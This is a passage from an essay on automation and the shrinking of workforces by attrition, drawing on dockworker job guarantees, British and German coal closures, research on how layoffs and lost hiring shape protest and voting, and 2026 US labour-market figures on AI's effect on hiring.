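The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represented dockworkers from Maine to Texas, resisted longer. In 1958 its New York members refused to handle containers that other workers had packed away from the pier. Two years later arbitrators ordered New York employers to pay a royalty of 35 cents to $1 on each ton of containerised cargo, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology North Atlantic Longshoremen 1934-71* (1972). But the union would not give up the 20-man gang. Stowe writes that every contract renewal in a decade had led to a strike and a Taft-Hartley injunction, and all but one had led to a second strike when the injunction ran out.

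New York's dock workforce was already shrinking for a different reason. In 1953 New York and New Jersey set up a Waterfront Commission to fight corruption on the docks, and it began removing from the register men who rarely worked. Employment fell from 51,282 in the contract year 1951–52 to 27,134 ten years later. The share of men working fewer than 700 hours a year fell from 53% to 17%, and the loss of these casual workers accounts for more than nine-tenths of the drop in employment. The number with at least 1,600 hours of work rose from about 13,500 to 15,000. So the workforce could halve while jobs improved for those who depended on it, at least when most of the people who left had other sources of income. Stowe does not say what happened to the men who left.

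The 1965 bargain over machines let employers cut the gang to 18 men in 1966 and 17 in 1967. In return, employers guaranteed regular longshoremen 1,600 hours' pay a year. Union members at first rejected the deal and went on strike, then New York accepted it in a second vote. After another strike, which lasted two months, the guarantee in New York rose in 1969 to 2,080 hours, or 40 hours a week all year.

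Under the guaranteed annual income, a man who had worked 700 hours in the qualifying year received the difference between the guarantee and what he had earned, including holiday pay and unemployment benefit. If he failed to report or refused work, he lost eight hours' pay for that day. Other ports had their own terms. Philadelphia started at 1,300 hours, and Hampton Roads, in Virginia, did not have a guarantee until 1969. In Boston, nobody who entered the industry after 1 October 1968 could draw it.

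The guarantee cost far more than anyone had planned. Its annual cost rose from $1.7 million at first to an estimated $70 million in 1983, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Longshoremen's concessions may slow spiraling shipping costs*. If the register shrank steadily in the 1980s, it held about 11,000 men that year, so the guarantee cost roughly $6,300 per registered man and much more per man who drew it. A study published by an industry institute blamed it for "jeopardizing the competitive position of the port". In 1984 employers and the union narrowed eligibility.

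The workforce shrank steadily. The first four counts in the table come from Freeman's *A Useful and Remunerative Job*, and the last comes from Capital & Main, which gives no exact year for it.

| Year | Longshoremen in the port of New York | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 35,000 | |
| 1970 | 21,600 | −3% |
| 1980 | 13,100 | −5% |
| 1989 | 8,000 | −5% |
| Later | 3,500 | |

A decline of 5% a year is close to what an employer could expect from a settled, ageing workforce with few quits. The guarantee probably slowed the decline. A man with no work could collect nearly a full year's basic pay as long as he stayed on the register, so he had little reason to look for another job. New York law, as published by the State Senate, requires the Waterfront Commission to count guaranteed pay as actual work when it decides whom to remove. This protected idle men from the rule that had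 removed the casual workers. The Pacific employers had avoided some of this cost in 1966 by penalising men who stayed too long.

In 2005, about four decades after the guarantee began, a tax on containers still paid for it, according to *Strife on the Waterfront a Reaction to 1950s Technology* (Levinson 2012). Payments can last that long when a plan covers young existing workers, since a man who qualified at 25 in 1966 would have been 64 in 2005.

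Not every Atlantic or Gulf port softened the decline this much. ILA membership in New Orleans fell from 12,000 to about a tenth of that by 1993, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Twilight of the Working Man All Too Evident at Dockside*. In New York, the decline was 77% between 1954 and 1989. The guarantee changed what happened to the men more than it changed the eventual size of the workforce.

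### Britain's protected register

Britain protected its dockworkers by law. From 1947 the National Dock Labour Scheme kept a register of dockers in most of the large ports, and only registered men could do dock work there. Unions held half the seats on the boards that ran the scheme, so an employer could not dismiss a registered docker without their consent. In 1967 the government ended daily hiring and gave each registered man a permanent employer.

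Containers let companies move packing to inland depots, where the Scheme did not apply and wages were lower. Dockers picketed the depots in 1972. In July a court jailed five of them for defying an order to stop, and a wave of sympathy strikes followed until the court freed them a few days later. A national dock strike began the same week and lasted about three weeks, and the government declared a state of emergency. The strike ended after a committee under the port chairman Lord Aldington and the union leader Jack Jones proposed larger severance payments. The committee also proposed moving registered dockers to another employer if theirs closed, which made registration close to a job for life.

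From then on, employers could shrink the workforce only by paying men to leave. The register fell from about 40,000 in 1972 to about 9,400 in 1989, or roughly 8% a year. That was faster than in New York, where idle men could stay and collect guaranteed pay. The British case suggests that a workforce can shrink quickly despite a strict ban on dismissals if severance pay is generous enough.

But the Scheme did not cover every port. Felixstowe, a small harbour when the Scheme began, stayed outside it and became the country's largest container port. By the late 1980s many ships could avoid registered dockers. In April 1989 Margaret Thatcher's government announced that it would abolish the Scheme, with compensation of up to £35,000 for dockers who lost their jobs. The union's strike that July collapsed within a few weeks, and most of the formerly registered dockers left the industry over the next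 few years.

The dockers' legal guarantee lasted 42 years, but it did not give them enough power to defend it. It may even have hurt them, because the cost of registered labour gave shipping companies a reason to use ports outside the Scheme. It is hard to say how much of Felixstowe's growth was due to this, since the port was also close to the main European shipping routes.

### The Pacific union after 1990

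American dockworkers kept control of their ports and became very well paid. In 1999, Pacific longshoremen paid for at least 2,000 hours earned an average of $101,554, clerks $122,466 and foremen $160,832, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA Annual Report 1999*. The employers were unhappy with the rules that went with this pay, and the *PMA Annual Report 1998* described their problems as "surprisingly akin" to those that had led to the 1960 agreement.

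The next confrontation was over computers. Clerks had traditionally recorded cargo as it moved through the port, and under the old rules they retyped information that computers already held. In 2002 employers wanted to use scanners and electronic records instead. Union officials told the Taipei Times (2002) that theirs was an enlightened union that had often accepted technology, and cited the agreements of the 1960s. The same article includes a union view that it negotiated "for the next generation of longshoremen", which is almost the reverse of the 1960 bargain that Hoffer had criticised for selling the next generation's conditions.

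When the talks failed, the employers accused the union of deliberately working slowly and locked out about 10,500 dockworkers at 29 ports. After ten days, President George W. Bush obtained a Taft-Hartley order that reopened the ports. The contract that followed let employers introduce the new systems in exchange for a guarantee that existing clerks would not lose their jobs because of the systems. Employers would therefore cut posts only as clerks retired or left.

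The price was much higher than in 1960. Employers expected their annual contributions for health benefits to rise from $235 million to $400 million by 2007–08, and for pensions from $23 million to $148 million, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal's *Cost of Dockworkers’ Benefits Higher Than Shippers Expected*. The combined increase of $290 million a year is about $27,600 per dockworker. Some of this was ordinary medical inflation and some went to retirees, so it overstates what the employers paid for the technology. But it shows how expensive concessions can become when a small workforce can stop a large volume of trade.

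In 2008 the union went further and accepted automated terminals, including driverless machines that move containers. Two operators in Los Angeles and Long Beach then built them. The pay guarantee remained in place. Portland's container terminal lost nearly all its ships in the 2010s, and the port's longshoremen still received more than $1 million in a year under the guarantee, HeraldNet's *Portland dock work wanes but pay doesn’t, thanks to union plan* reports.

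Office work was the next source of conflict. In 2012 a few hundred clerical workers went on strike at Los Angeles and Long Beach, and thousands of longshoremen refused to cross their picket lines, which affected about $1 billion of trade a day. Levinson traces the dispute to a gap in the 1960 agreement, which covered cargo handling. Nobody could foresee that computers would take over planning and record-keeping, or that warehouses and repair shops would move inland, so each later change has led to a new argument about whose work it is.

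### The 2024 strike on the Atlantic coast

The ILA took a harder line. Its 2018 contract already banned fully automated terminals, and its president, Harold Daggett, wanted to tighten the restrictions when the contract expired on 30 September 2024. About 45,000 dockworkers at ports from Maine to Texas went on strike the next day. President Joe Biden declined to use the Taft-Hartley Act to suspend the strike. It ended after three days, when employers agreed to raise wages by about 62% over six years and both sides postponed the question of automation until January.

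The dispute in those talks was mainly about cranes that stack containers with little human control. Employers argued that the cranes fit more containers onto the same land, so ports with no room to expand could handle more cargo and would eventually need more workers. The union saw them as a step towards terminals without people. In December, President-elect Donald Trump met Daggett and took the union's side. He wrote that the money automation saved was "nowhere near the distress, hurt, and harm it causes for American Workers".

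The two sides reached a deal on 8 January 2025, a week before a second strike was due to start. It kept the ban on full automation and let employers add semi-automated cranes as long as they also added workers. Almost 99% of voting members approved it in February. In November 2025 the union met dockworkers' unions from other countries in Lisbon to organise joint opposition to automated terminals.

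Trump's position was a change from that of Nixon and Bush, who had both used the courts to reopen ports. In 2024, neither Biden nor Trump wanted to. A few tens of thousands of dockworkers do not decide a national election, so their votes are unlikely to fully explain his position. He may have seen dockworkers as a popular symbol of industrial work, or supporting them as a way to win over union members elsewhere.

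### Guarantees or a chokepoint?

One could blame these disputes on the earlier guarantees. Employers protected the incumbents and let the workforce shrink until it was small, well paid and expert in the machines. The remaining workers had more to lose from the next round of automation, and their pay was now a small share of the cost of shipping, so employers could afford to meet their demands. Greenwald puts dockside costs at up to half the total in 1950 and only about 1% by 1975. Capital & Main attributes dockworkers' high pay to their small numbers, their skills, their powerful unions and the fact that nobody can move their work elsewhere. Compensated attrition helped reduce their numbers and kept their unions alive. Even with fewer members, the ILA could pay thirty of its top officials more than $9 million in 2023, according to News From The States.

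On this view, employers who pay for attrition leave unions able to block future machines. Layoffs would have been harsher, but they might have broken the unions.

History gives this argument only partial support, because the unions' power is older than the guarantees. The Pacific dockworkers closed the coast for weeks in 1934, long before anyone paid them to accept machines. The ILA stopped Atlantic ports repeatedly in the 1950s and early 1960s, with no guaranteed income. It did not always rely on persuasion, and City Journal describes vandalism and beatings on the New York docks in 1953 and 1954, when the union was fighting off rivals. Control of a chokepoint, a place that trade cannot easily avoid, is enough to explain these events.

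New York's newspaper printers are a useful comparison because they had job guarantees but lost their power to stop production. Until the 1970s their union had a near-veto over new typesetting machines. In 1974, after managers at the *Daily News* showed they could publish without the printers, the union signed an eleven-year contract with the *News* and *The New York Times*. About 1,800 printers got jobs for life, and the newspapers got an unlimited right to automate and to shrink the workforce by attrition. Freeman writes that composing rooms became "ghost towns" within a few years. The union survived only by merging with a larger one, and by then managers could publish a newspaper with most of their workers on strike.

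The British case supports the same conclusion. Dockers on the register had the strongest legal guarantee of all, but it could not protect them once ships could use Felixstowe. Guarantees seem to give workers a lasting veto only if the employer still needs those workers.

The American dockworkers' contracts preserved their right to do whatever work was left, a right the printers gave up. Under the 1960 agreement, the employer could drop a task but could not hand it to outsiders, and the ILWU spent the next fifty years arguing over which new tasks this covered. An employer who wants to pay for attrition without giving the union a future veto would have to buy the right to the remaining work as well. That would probably cost much more, and a union that controls a chokepoint might refuse to sell it.

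Control of the chokepoint does not explain everything either. The ILWU has more control over its ports than the ILA, yet it accepted driverless machines in 2008 while the ILA kept its ban. One ILWU agreement covers almost all cargo handling on the West Coast, while the ILA competes with other unions and non-union companies, as Crawford (2022) points out in *Crawford Compensation Study July 2022*, research done for the Pacific employers. The unions' strategies have differed since the 1950s, when Bridges decided to sell the work rules and the ILA decided to defend them, and employers have more to gain from bargaining with a union that is willing to sell its veto.

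It is also unclear how much the unions have slowed automation. The US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported in 2024 that all ten of the largest American container ports used some automation, though generally no more than the foreign ports it studied. But automated terminals are rare everywhere, even though Rotterdam opened its first in 1993. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental research body, counted about 50 in 2021, with roughly 4% of the world's container capacity, and found that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. Automation saves labour, but it needs a large investment and works best where wages are high and land is scarce, which probably explains much of the slow adoption.

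Employers have a stronger argument against the ILA's ban when they say it stops them from trying automation. An automated terminal that would be unprofitable today might be profitable in 2028 if the machines improve, but the current contract would still forbid it. The contract expires on 30 September 2030, after which the union can strike again.

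## How job loss turns into votes, protest and demands for regulation

A dockworkers' union can close a port to oppose a machine, but most people who lose work to machines have no such union. Before their loss affects an election or a law, they have to notice it, blame somebody for it, find others with the same complaint, and get a union or a political party to take it up. If half of them dropped out at each of these four steps, only about six in every hundred would be left.

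In practice the steps overlap. Officials of a strong union notice job losses, decide who is at fault and call a meeting on behalf of the members, which partly explains why dockworkers bargained over machines much more effectively than telephone operators did. Attrition makes every step harder for people without such a union, though it does less to quiet workers who keep their jobs in a shrinking occupation.

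### Noticing the loss

In the imaginary office that shrinks from 100 clerks to 50, attrition removes about 68 openings over seven years. Suppose 20 people would have applied for each one. Of those 1,360 applicants, 68 would have been hired, but nobody can tell which ones. Each applicant has lost a one-in-twenty chance of a job. To them, this is a slightly longer job search, which they could just as easily blame on a weak economy or a bad interview.

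Unemployed people often do not blame automation for their situation. *Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) cites a 2014 survey of unemployed Americans who were able to work, in which more than a third named automation as a prime reason they were out of work, but most did not.

But people can notice that they have fallen short without knowing which job they missed. In *Disappointed Expectations*, Kurer and van Staalduinen (2022) tested how falling short affects voting, using a German survey that follows households over decades. They trained an algorithm to predict a person's occupational status from their father's job and education and their own sex, age, school grades and childhood region. They then compared the prediction with the status each person had reached by 2018, on a scale that reflects the typical education and pay of each occupation.

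People whose status was lower than predicted were more likely to abstain or to vote for a radical party of the left or right in the 2017 federal election. A shortfall of one standard deviation, about 15 points on the scale, was associated with an increase of 1 to 2 percentage points in each of these outcomes and a decrease of about 3 percentage points in support for mainstream parties. These increases are modest, though only about 14% of the sample voted for radical parties.

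This is indirect evidence about entrants, since the shortfall could come from illness, bad luck or choice as well as from automation. The comparison also covers only one election, so it cannot show that disappointment changed anyone's vote. It does suggest that a hiring freeze can affect the votes of people who have never heard of it. To demand a tax on software or a limit on its use, they would also have to connect their disappointment to software.

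### Deciding whose fault it is

Whether people blame an employer depends on what they think it owed the person who lost out. For *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (1986), Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler telephoned randomly chosen residents of Toronto and Vancouver in 1984 and 1985 and described decisions by imaginary firms. In one story, a photocopying shop pays its only employee $9 an hour. A local factory closes, unemployment rises, and other shops start hiring reliable workers at $7. Among 98 people, 83% called it unfair for the owner to cut the employee's pay to $7, but only 27% of another 125 called it unfair to pay a replacement $7 after the employee left.

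Kahneman and colleagues explain this with the "reference transaction", the existing terms against which people judge a change. The current employee has a claim to the $9 wage that a newcomer doesn't have. People also mind losses more than missed gains. In another pair of questions, 61% thought it unfair to cut pay by 10%, but only 20% objected when a company with average pay cancelled an annual bonus of 10%.

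By the same reasoning, dismissing a clerk violates a claim, while failing to hire one does not. But this extends the finding beyond the survey, which concerned pay in a case where somebody still got the photocopying job. An applicant who gets no job has lost more than $2 an hour, and people might judge that more harshly.

Kahneman and colleagues argue that people judge fairness against a reference transaction because it is normal, whether or not it is just, and that they tend to accept any stable state of affairs in time. After an office has hired no clerks for ten years, people may see that as normal, which would make a delayed backlash less likely.

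In *When Are Layoffs Acceptable?*, Charness and Levine surveyed people about job cuts by telephone in Vancouver, Toronto and California's Silicon Valley in 1997 and 1998. They described a company that needed fewer staff, giving different people different versions to rate from 0 (very unfair) to 3 (completely fair). The table gives the average ratings.

| What the company did | Canada | Silicon Valley |
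|---|---|---|
| Laid people off because demand for its product fell | 1.71 | 1.58 |
| Laid people off because of new technology | 1.57 | 1.71 |
| Laid people off because employees had suggested improvements | 1.37 | 1.39 |
| Laid people off gently, with notice, severance pay and help finding work | 2.35 | 2.03 |
| Laid people off harshly, with two weeks' warning | 0.88 | 1.05 |

People objected to job cuts caused by new technology no more than to cuts caused by a fall in demand. This surprised Charness and Levine, because new technology should leave a company better able to pay. They suggest that people may have assumed the company had to adopt the technology to stay in business. How the company treated those who left mattered far more than the reason for the cuts.

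Another version came close to attrition. The company promised to lay off nobody, but many employees would have to retrain and some might have to move to another city. Canadians rated the fairness of this 2.67, against 2.55 for gentle layoffs in the same circumstances, and people in Silicon Valley rated it 2.01, against 2.12. Neither difference was statistically significant, and only 24 Canadians rated the promise. Respondents seemed to find gentle layoffs about as fair as no layoffs. Because the company kept its surplus staff, this version does not show how people would judge leaving vacancies unfilled.

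In a small follow-up, students interviewed 30 commuters for each of several versions. Gentle layoffs scored about 2.3, severance pay without the other help scored 2.0, and knowing that layoffs were likely but getting no severance pay scored 1.4. With so few people the differences are uncertain, but money seems to have mattered more than warning. If an employer mainly fears public blame, buying people out may work as well as waiting for them to leave. The respondents were bystanders judging imaginary companies, and those in Silicon Valley lived where unemployment was 2.6%.

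Layoffs can also anger the people who stay. In *Measuring Indirect Effects of Unfair Employer Behavior on Worker Productivity*, Heinz, Jeworrek and colleagues (2017) ran a field experiment in a call centre, where they laid off some workers between two shifts. The remaining workers were generally content with their own pay and treatment. But they were less satisfied with how management had treated their colleagues than workers in groups without a layoff were, according to Naked Capitalism's *Indirect Effects of Unfair Employer Behavior on Workplace Performance* (2017). They objected both to the layoffs themselves and to management's picking people at random. A layoff therefore gives the whole workforce a reason to blame management, which a colleague's departure for a better job does not.

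Being replaced by a machine has a more complicated effect. Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni ran 11 scenario studies and surveys with more than 2,000 people in Europe and North America, according to the Technical University of Munich's *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019). In several, people read about a firm that needed to cut costs and could replace its staff with new employees or robots. The researchers randomly assigned some readers to judge as observers and others to imagine that their own job was at stake, according to Boston University's *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot* (2019).

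*People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers* (Reynolds, 2019) reports that 67% of observers preferred a firm to replace workers with other people rather than machines, compared with only 40% of people who imagined losing their own job. People compare themselves less with a machine than with another person, so losing a job to a machine hurts their self-esteem less. The same people still thought machines were a greater threat to their future in the workforce. The pattern also held among people who had recently become unemployed.

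Replacement by a machine seems to increase the public's disapproval while reducing the personal resentment of the person replaced, who has the most reason to organise. Fuchs thought that employee representatives might react less strongly to automation than to causes such as outsourcing. The Pacific dock strike of 1971 fits this fairly well, since dockworkers accepted the cranes but not the loss of container packing to other workers. However, scenario studies ask people to imagine losing a job, so they leave out the effects of lost income and a long search for work.

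### Finding others with the same complaint

The clearest evidence that machines can cause mass protest comes from the "Captain Swing" riots in rural England, which Caprettini and Voth (2020) studied in *Rage against the Machines*. The riots began in Kent in August 1830 and grew to more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities. Farm labourers had earned up to half of their winter income by threshing, or beating grain out of its husks by hand. A horse-powered threshing machine increased output per worker about fivefold.

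Caprettini and Voth located the machines by searching 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned them and adding those listed in official farming surveys. The probability of a riot was 26.1% in parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% in parishes without one.

This direct comparison could mislead if farmers avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type to estimate the machines' effect. Wheat was the only grain worth threshing with the early machines, and farmers mostly grew it on light soils. Parishes with light soil had more machines and more riots in 1830–32, but no more unrest in earlier decades. By this method, each additional recorded machine led to about 6.5 more riots, while the direct comparison gave fewer than 0.4.

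The higher figure may overstate the effect of each machine, because newspapers mentioned very few of them. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but advertisements had mentioned a machine in only 36 of those parishes. If each recorded machine represents about nine real ones, the effect is closer to 0.7 riots per machine, which is still large compared with the average of 0.3 riots per parish.

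Labourers could easily find others with the same complaint, since they lived in the same villages and lost the same income in the same months. Farm labourers were also the largest group of workers in most English counties. The effect of a machine was only a third as large in the half of parishes closer to an industrial town, where a labourer could more easily find other work. It was larger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to keep animals. These comparisons are less certain than the main result, because Caprettini and Voth could not use the soil method for them.

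They interpret the pattern using the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit" (leaving a bad situation) and "voice" (protesting against it). Attrition relies on exit, since an employer's staff shrinks as people leave for better jobs. It should therefore cause little backlash where better jobs are available, as they were for young women who became typists instead of telephone operators. Where other employers have also stopped hiring, workers remain together in the same workplace, and many have been there long enough to trust one another.

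Caprettini and Voth contrast the rapid job losses in threshing with more gradual changes that affected a small part of the workforce, such as telephone operators and secretaries. But threshing machines did not arrive suddenly. Andrew Meikle invented one in 1786, and farmers adopted them slowly until about 1810 and faster after that. Light-soil parishes were no more restless than others during the two decades when the machines spread fastest. The unrest then came within months, after a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium. Caprettini and Voth measure how many machines a parish had by 1830, which captures the size and local concentration of the loss. In its timing, the unrest looks more like a delayed backlash than immediate resistance to a shock.

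The rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830, but the army suppressed the unrest and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. *Rage Against the Machines*, a working-paper version, reported that machine adoption and patenting then slowed for decades in the riot areas, which would mean the protest was effective. This claim is weaker evidence than the rest because the published article leaves it out. Writing for the LSE, Caprettini and Voth concluded that governments may do better to expand welfare and alternative employment than to slow the adoption of technology.

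### How votes change where machines or imports arrive

Voters today seldom destroy property over automation, so economists look for its political effects in election results. Frey and colleagues compared the Republican share of the two-party vote in 2012 and 2016 across the United States. They estimated how much each local area's exposure to industrial robots had grown, using much the same method that Dauth and colleagues used for Germany.

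Support for Donald Trump rose more where exposure to robots had grown more, even among areas in the same state and after allowing for trade, offshoring and the decline of routine jobs. Frey and colleagues calculated, in what they call a back-of-the-envelope exercise, that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton if exposure had not increased in the years just before the election. Trump won each of the three states by less than one percentage point, so robots could have decided the election without changing many minds, as could almost anything else that moved a few voters there.

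Research on trade links the same result to a different cause. In *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), David Autor, David Dorn, Gordon Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi studied American areas whose industries faced growing competition from China. In a separate note on the 2016 election, they calculated that Clinton would have won the same three states if Chinese imports had grown half as fast. Both calculations can be right, because a narrow result can depend on several things, but it would be wrong to add the effects together and conclude that job losses determined the election.

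Their main study also shows that the same kind of loss can lead to opposite politics. Among counties that faced more import competition, majority-white ones became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, and majority-minority ones became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. Moderate Democrats lost ground in both. But import competition probably makes blame and organisation easier than automation does, because it often closes whole factories and politicians can blame a foreign country for it.

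Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig came closest to including people whom employers never hired. Their 2021 study, *Individual Vulnerability to Industrial Robot Adoption Increases Support for the Radical Right*, used surveys from 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. A person's current job is a poor guide to how automation has affected them. A man who would have worked in a car plant thirty years earlier may now be a security guard, a job that looks safe from robots. So the researchers estimated which occupations each person would probably have entered before industrial robots arrived, and combined this with how automatable those occupations were and how quickly the country was installing robots.

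People with more exposure by this measure were more likely to support the radical right. This counts against the claim that attrition defuses political reactions, because the security guard may never have lost a job. It matters less to employers who only want to avoid limits on robots, since radical-right parties in this period campaigned mainly on immigration and Europe.

The table sets out what each study can say about the pace of job loss.

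| Study | What varies | Speed, size or local concentration | Political result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caprettini and Voth | Threshing machines in a parish by 1830 | Size and local concentration | Riot probability of 26.1% with machines, 13.6% without |
| Frey and colleagues | Growth in local robot exposure between two elections | Size and speed together, by area | Higher Republican vote share, perhaps decisive in three states |
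| Anelli and colleagues | National robot adoption and each person's likely occupation | Size and speed together, by person | More support for the radical right |
| Autor and colleagues | Growth in competing Chinese imports | Size and speed together, by area (trade, not automation) | Republican gains, fewer moderates |

A study that measures job losses over a fixed period cannot separate the effects of size and speed, because an area with a larger loss also has a faster one. None of these studies compares places that lost the same number of jobs over different lengths of time, a comparison needed to learn whether attrition reduces backlash.

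AI's effect on votes will be harder to study than that of robots. Robots are used in particular factories, but AI affects office work that is spread across many employers, often in cities whose residents already vote differently from the rest of the country. Most of the evidence on AI and politics is still about attitudes, as in the survey experiment by Boffa, Levi and colleagues.

Widespread public support for a policy may also fail to produce it. Frey and colleagues cite a 2017 Pew Research Center survey in which 85% of Americans favoured policies to restrict machines to hazardous jobs, yet no such law followed. In 2016, voters unhappy with how automation had affected their towns could choose a candidate who promised tariffs and less immigration, but neither major party offered a limit on robots.

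### People who keep their jobs

*The Declining Middle* (Kurer, 2020) found that workers who stay in routine jobs, such as clerical and assembly work, are the ones who move towards the populist right, even though they should have the least reason to be angry if attrition spares them. The study surveyed the same people repeatedly in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Among those who started in routine jobs, it compared people who stayed with people who moved to other jobs or lost their work.

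People who stay in a declining occupation differ from those who leave, in ways that also affect how they vote. Kurer adjusted for this by weighting each person by how likely their career path was, given their earlier history. The weighting makes people on different paths similar in the characteristics the surveys recorded, but it cannot correct for anything the surveys missed, such as how attached someone is to the place where they grew up.

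Kurer concluded that support for right-wing populist parties comes from a sense of relative decline among people who are still in work, not from unemployment or acute hardship. Those who lose their jobs tend to respond with economic demands, while those who keep their jobs worry about their place in society and become more open to parties that promise to restore an earlier order. In an earlier version of the paper, Kurer also found that support for populists fades once people leave routine work.

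Kurer describes a gradual decline of routine work by attrition, in which many people keep their jobs until they retire. Kurer and Gallego, in *Distributional consequences of technological change*, found that about 64% of British routine workers stayed in routine work for as long as the survey followed them. Routine jobs still make up 25% to 30% of employment in rich democracies, so the people who keep their jobs during a slow decline are a much larger group of voters than those who lose work in any one year.

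A clerk in the imaginary office could be one of them. After five years of attrition, nobody has promoted her, because there are no juniors to supervise, and her daughter cannot get a job there. Neither severance pay nor unemployment benefits would address her grievances. Kurer suggests that traditional welfare policy may therefore do little to stop the rise of the populist right.

Other research supports the idea that relative position matters. *Who is left behind* distinguishes falling in the income ranking from becoming poorer, since someone's pay can rise while others overtake them, and links this loss of status to voting for the radical right. Bekhtiar (2025) shows that the share of Austria's population working in manufacturing fell by about 36% between 1975 and 2020, while the share in any kind of work rose from 56.8% to 66.1%. The manufacturing decline was only about 1% a year, which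 almost any normal rate of retirements and resignations could cover. Yet the Austrian Freedom Party was among the first right-wing populist parties in Europe to win wide support, from the mid-1980s. Immigration and other issues also helped the party, so the timing alone proves little, but a slow decline in a growing labour market clearly did not keep it small.

Häusermann argues that unemployed and insecure workers, most of whom are in services, mainly abstain from voting. On this account, the skilled and routine manufacturing workers who used to be well protected are behind the rise of the populist right. So an entrant who moves between temporary jobs without finding a stable one may stop voting, while an incumbent who kept a job because their employer relied on attrition votes for a populist.

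Kurer's finding weakens the claim that attrition defuses discontent, but it does not prove a backlash. Kurer compares people within declining occupations, not fast declines with slow ones. If the same clerks had lost their jobs in one week, some would have turned to parties that promised better unemployment benefits and some might have gone on strike, but it is unclear whether the total effect on politics would have been larger or smaller.

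The other reason is that a vote for a party that wants less immigration does not stop, slow or tax a technology, so it is not backlash against automation. An employer who cares only about deployment speed might even prefer that its remaining workers blame immigrants rather than strike over the software. That advantage may not last, because a politician who has won over these voters can later oppose automation with little political risk, as Trump did when he backed the dockworkers against automated cranes in December 2024.

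### Coal in Britain and Germany

Britain and West Germany each had more than 600,000 coal miners in 1957, and both lost nearly all of those jobs, but at different paces. Comparing them holds the occupation roughly constant while the pace varies. Cheap oil and imported coal eliminated more of the jobs than machines did, so the comparison is useful for studying the effects of pace and compensation but provides little evidence about how people react to automation.

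For the first fourteen years, the British industry shrank about as peacefully as the German one would later. The number of miners fell from about 700,000 to under 300,000, or roughly 6% a year, without a national strike over closures. The nationalised Coal Board could often move men to other pits, and many others found factory work while unemployment was low.

In March 1984 the National Coal Board announced that it would close about 20 pits and cut about 20,000 jobs, roughly a tenth of the workforce, within a year. It said it would force nobody out and offered generous payments to miners who left. The plan was nominally compensated attrition, but it led to a year-long strike, one of the most bitter industrial disputes in postwar Britain.

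The miners had reasons to distrust the offer. Their leader, Arthur Scargill, said that the Board had a secret list of many more pits, and government papers released in 2014 showed that its chairman had discussed closing 75 in three years. More than three million people were unemployed, and a mining village often had no other large employer. A man who accepted the money might never work again, and his sons would have no jobs at the pit. The pace had risen and the alternatives had gone since the 1960s, so it is impossible to say which change mattered more.

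Even this strike showed how hard it is for workers to share a grievance. Most miners in Nottinghamshire thought their modern pits were safe and kept working, and the coal they dug helped the government hold out. The union went back without an agreement in March 1985. By the time the government sold the industry at the end of 1994, fewer than 20,000 of about 180,000 miners remained. That was an average fall of at least 20% a year, more than natural attrition among settled miners could have covered.

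West Germany spread its coal mine closures over sixty years. In 1968, after protests against the first wave, the government helped merge most of the Ruhr's mines into a single company, which could move men from a closing pit to one that still needed them. New York's landlords never organised such transfers for elevator operators. From the early 1970s the state also paid older miners an allowance for up to five years until they could draw a pension, so underground workers could stop at about 50. Miners' representatives held half the seats on the companies' supervisory boards and helped plan the closures. The workforce fell from about 600,000 in 1957 to about 33,000 in 2007, nearly 6% a year, about the same rate as in Britain's quiet period.

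In March 1997, when Helmut Kohl's government proposed cutting coal subsidies faster than planned, thousands of German miners went to Bonn and blocked the government district. Within days the government agreed to slow the cuts and shrink the industry without dismissals. A 2007 agreement set 2018 as the end date, and the last pit closed that December. The miners protested effectively when the pace of closures was about to increase and mostly accepted closures when it was not, which is good evidence that pace matters within one country and one industry.

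German taxpayers spent well over €100 billion on hard coal, because attrition there meant keeping unprofitable mines open until the miners were old enough to retire.

Later elections make the German success look less complete. In Gelsenkirchen, once one of the largest mining cities in the Ruhr, the far-right party Alternative for Germany won 17% in the 2017 federal election, against 12.6% nationally. In 2025 it came first there with nearly 25%, against about 21% nationally. Former British coalfields also moved away from Labour, which miners had traditionally supported. In the 2016 referendum, 52% of voters nationally chose to leave the European Union, compared with 68% in Barnsley, where miners had solidly backed the strike, and 71% in Mansfield, where most had worked through it. In 2019 the Conservatives won Bolsover, which a former miner had held for Labour since 1970.

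A referendum on Europe and a vote for one party among many are too different to show which country's coalfields became more discontented. Gelsenkirchen also lost much of its steel industry and has had some of the highest unemployment in Germany, so coal explains only part of its vote. In both countries, the pits stopped hiring. The German allowance went to men who had spent decades underground. People who left school after the hiring ended got nothing from it, and many of them still live and vote in the same towns.

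## How AI has reduced jobs so far: fewer hires or more layoffs

Young people in the former coalfields missed out on jobs they would once have been hired for, and economists have mostly found that AI is having a similar effect. Employers have hired fewer people in their early twenties for work that AI can do, without dismissing many more of the people who already do it. There are exceptions, some of them large.

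### The "low-hire, low-fire" labour market

American employers made 5.4 million hires in September 2026, equal to 3.4% of all jobs, compared with a monthly average of about 3.9% in 2019. Layoffs were low by historical standards, at about 1% of jobs a month. Economists at Goldman Sachs call this a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market. They wrote in November that the wave of AI layoffs many people had feared for 2026 had not arrived (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*).

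Later figures fit this description. In one week in late November, 181,000 people filed first-time claims for unemployment benefits, the fewest since 1969, according to Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026). Unemployment was 4%, although the country had 6,000 fewer jobs than in October.

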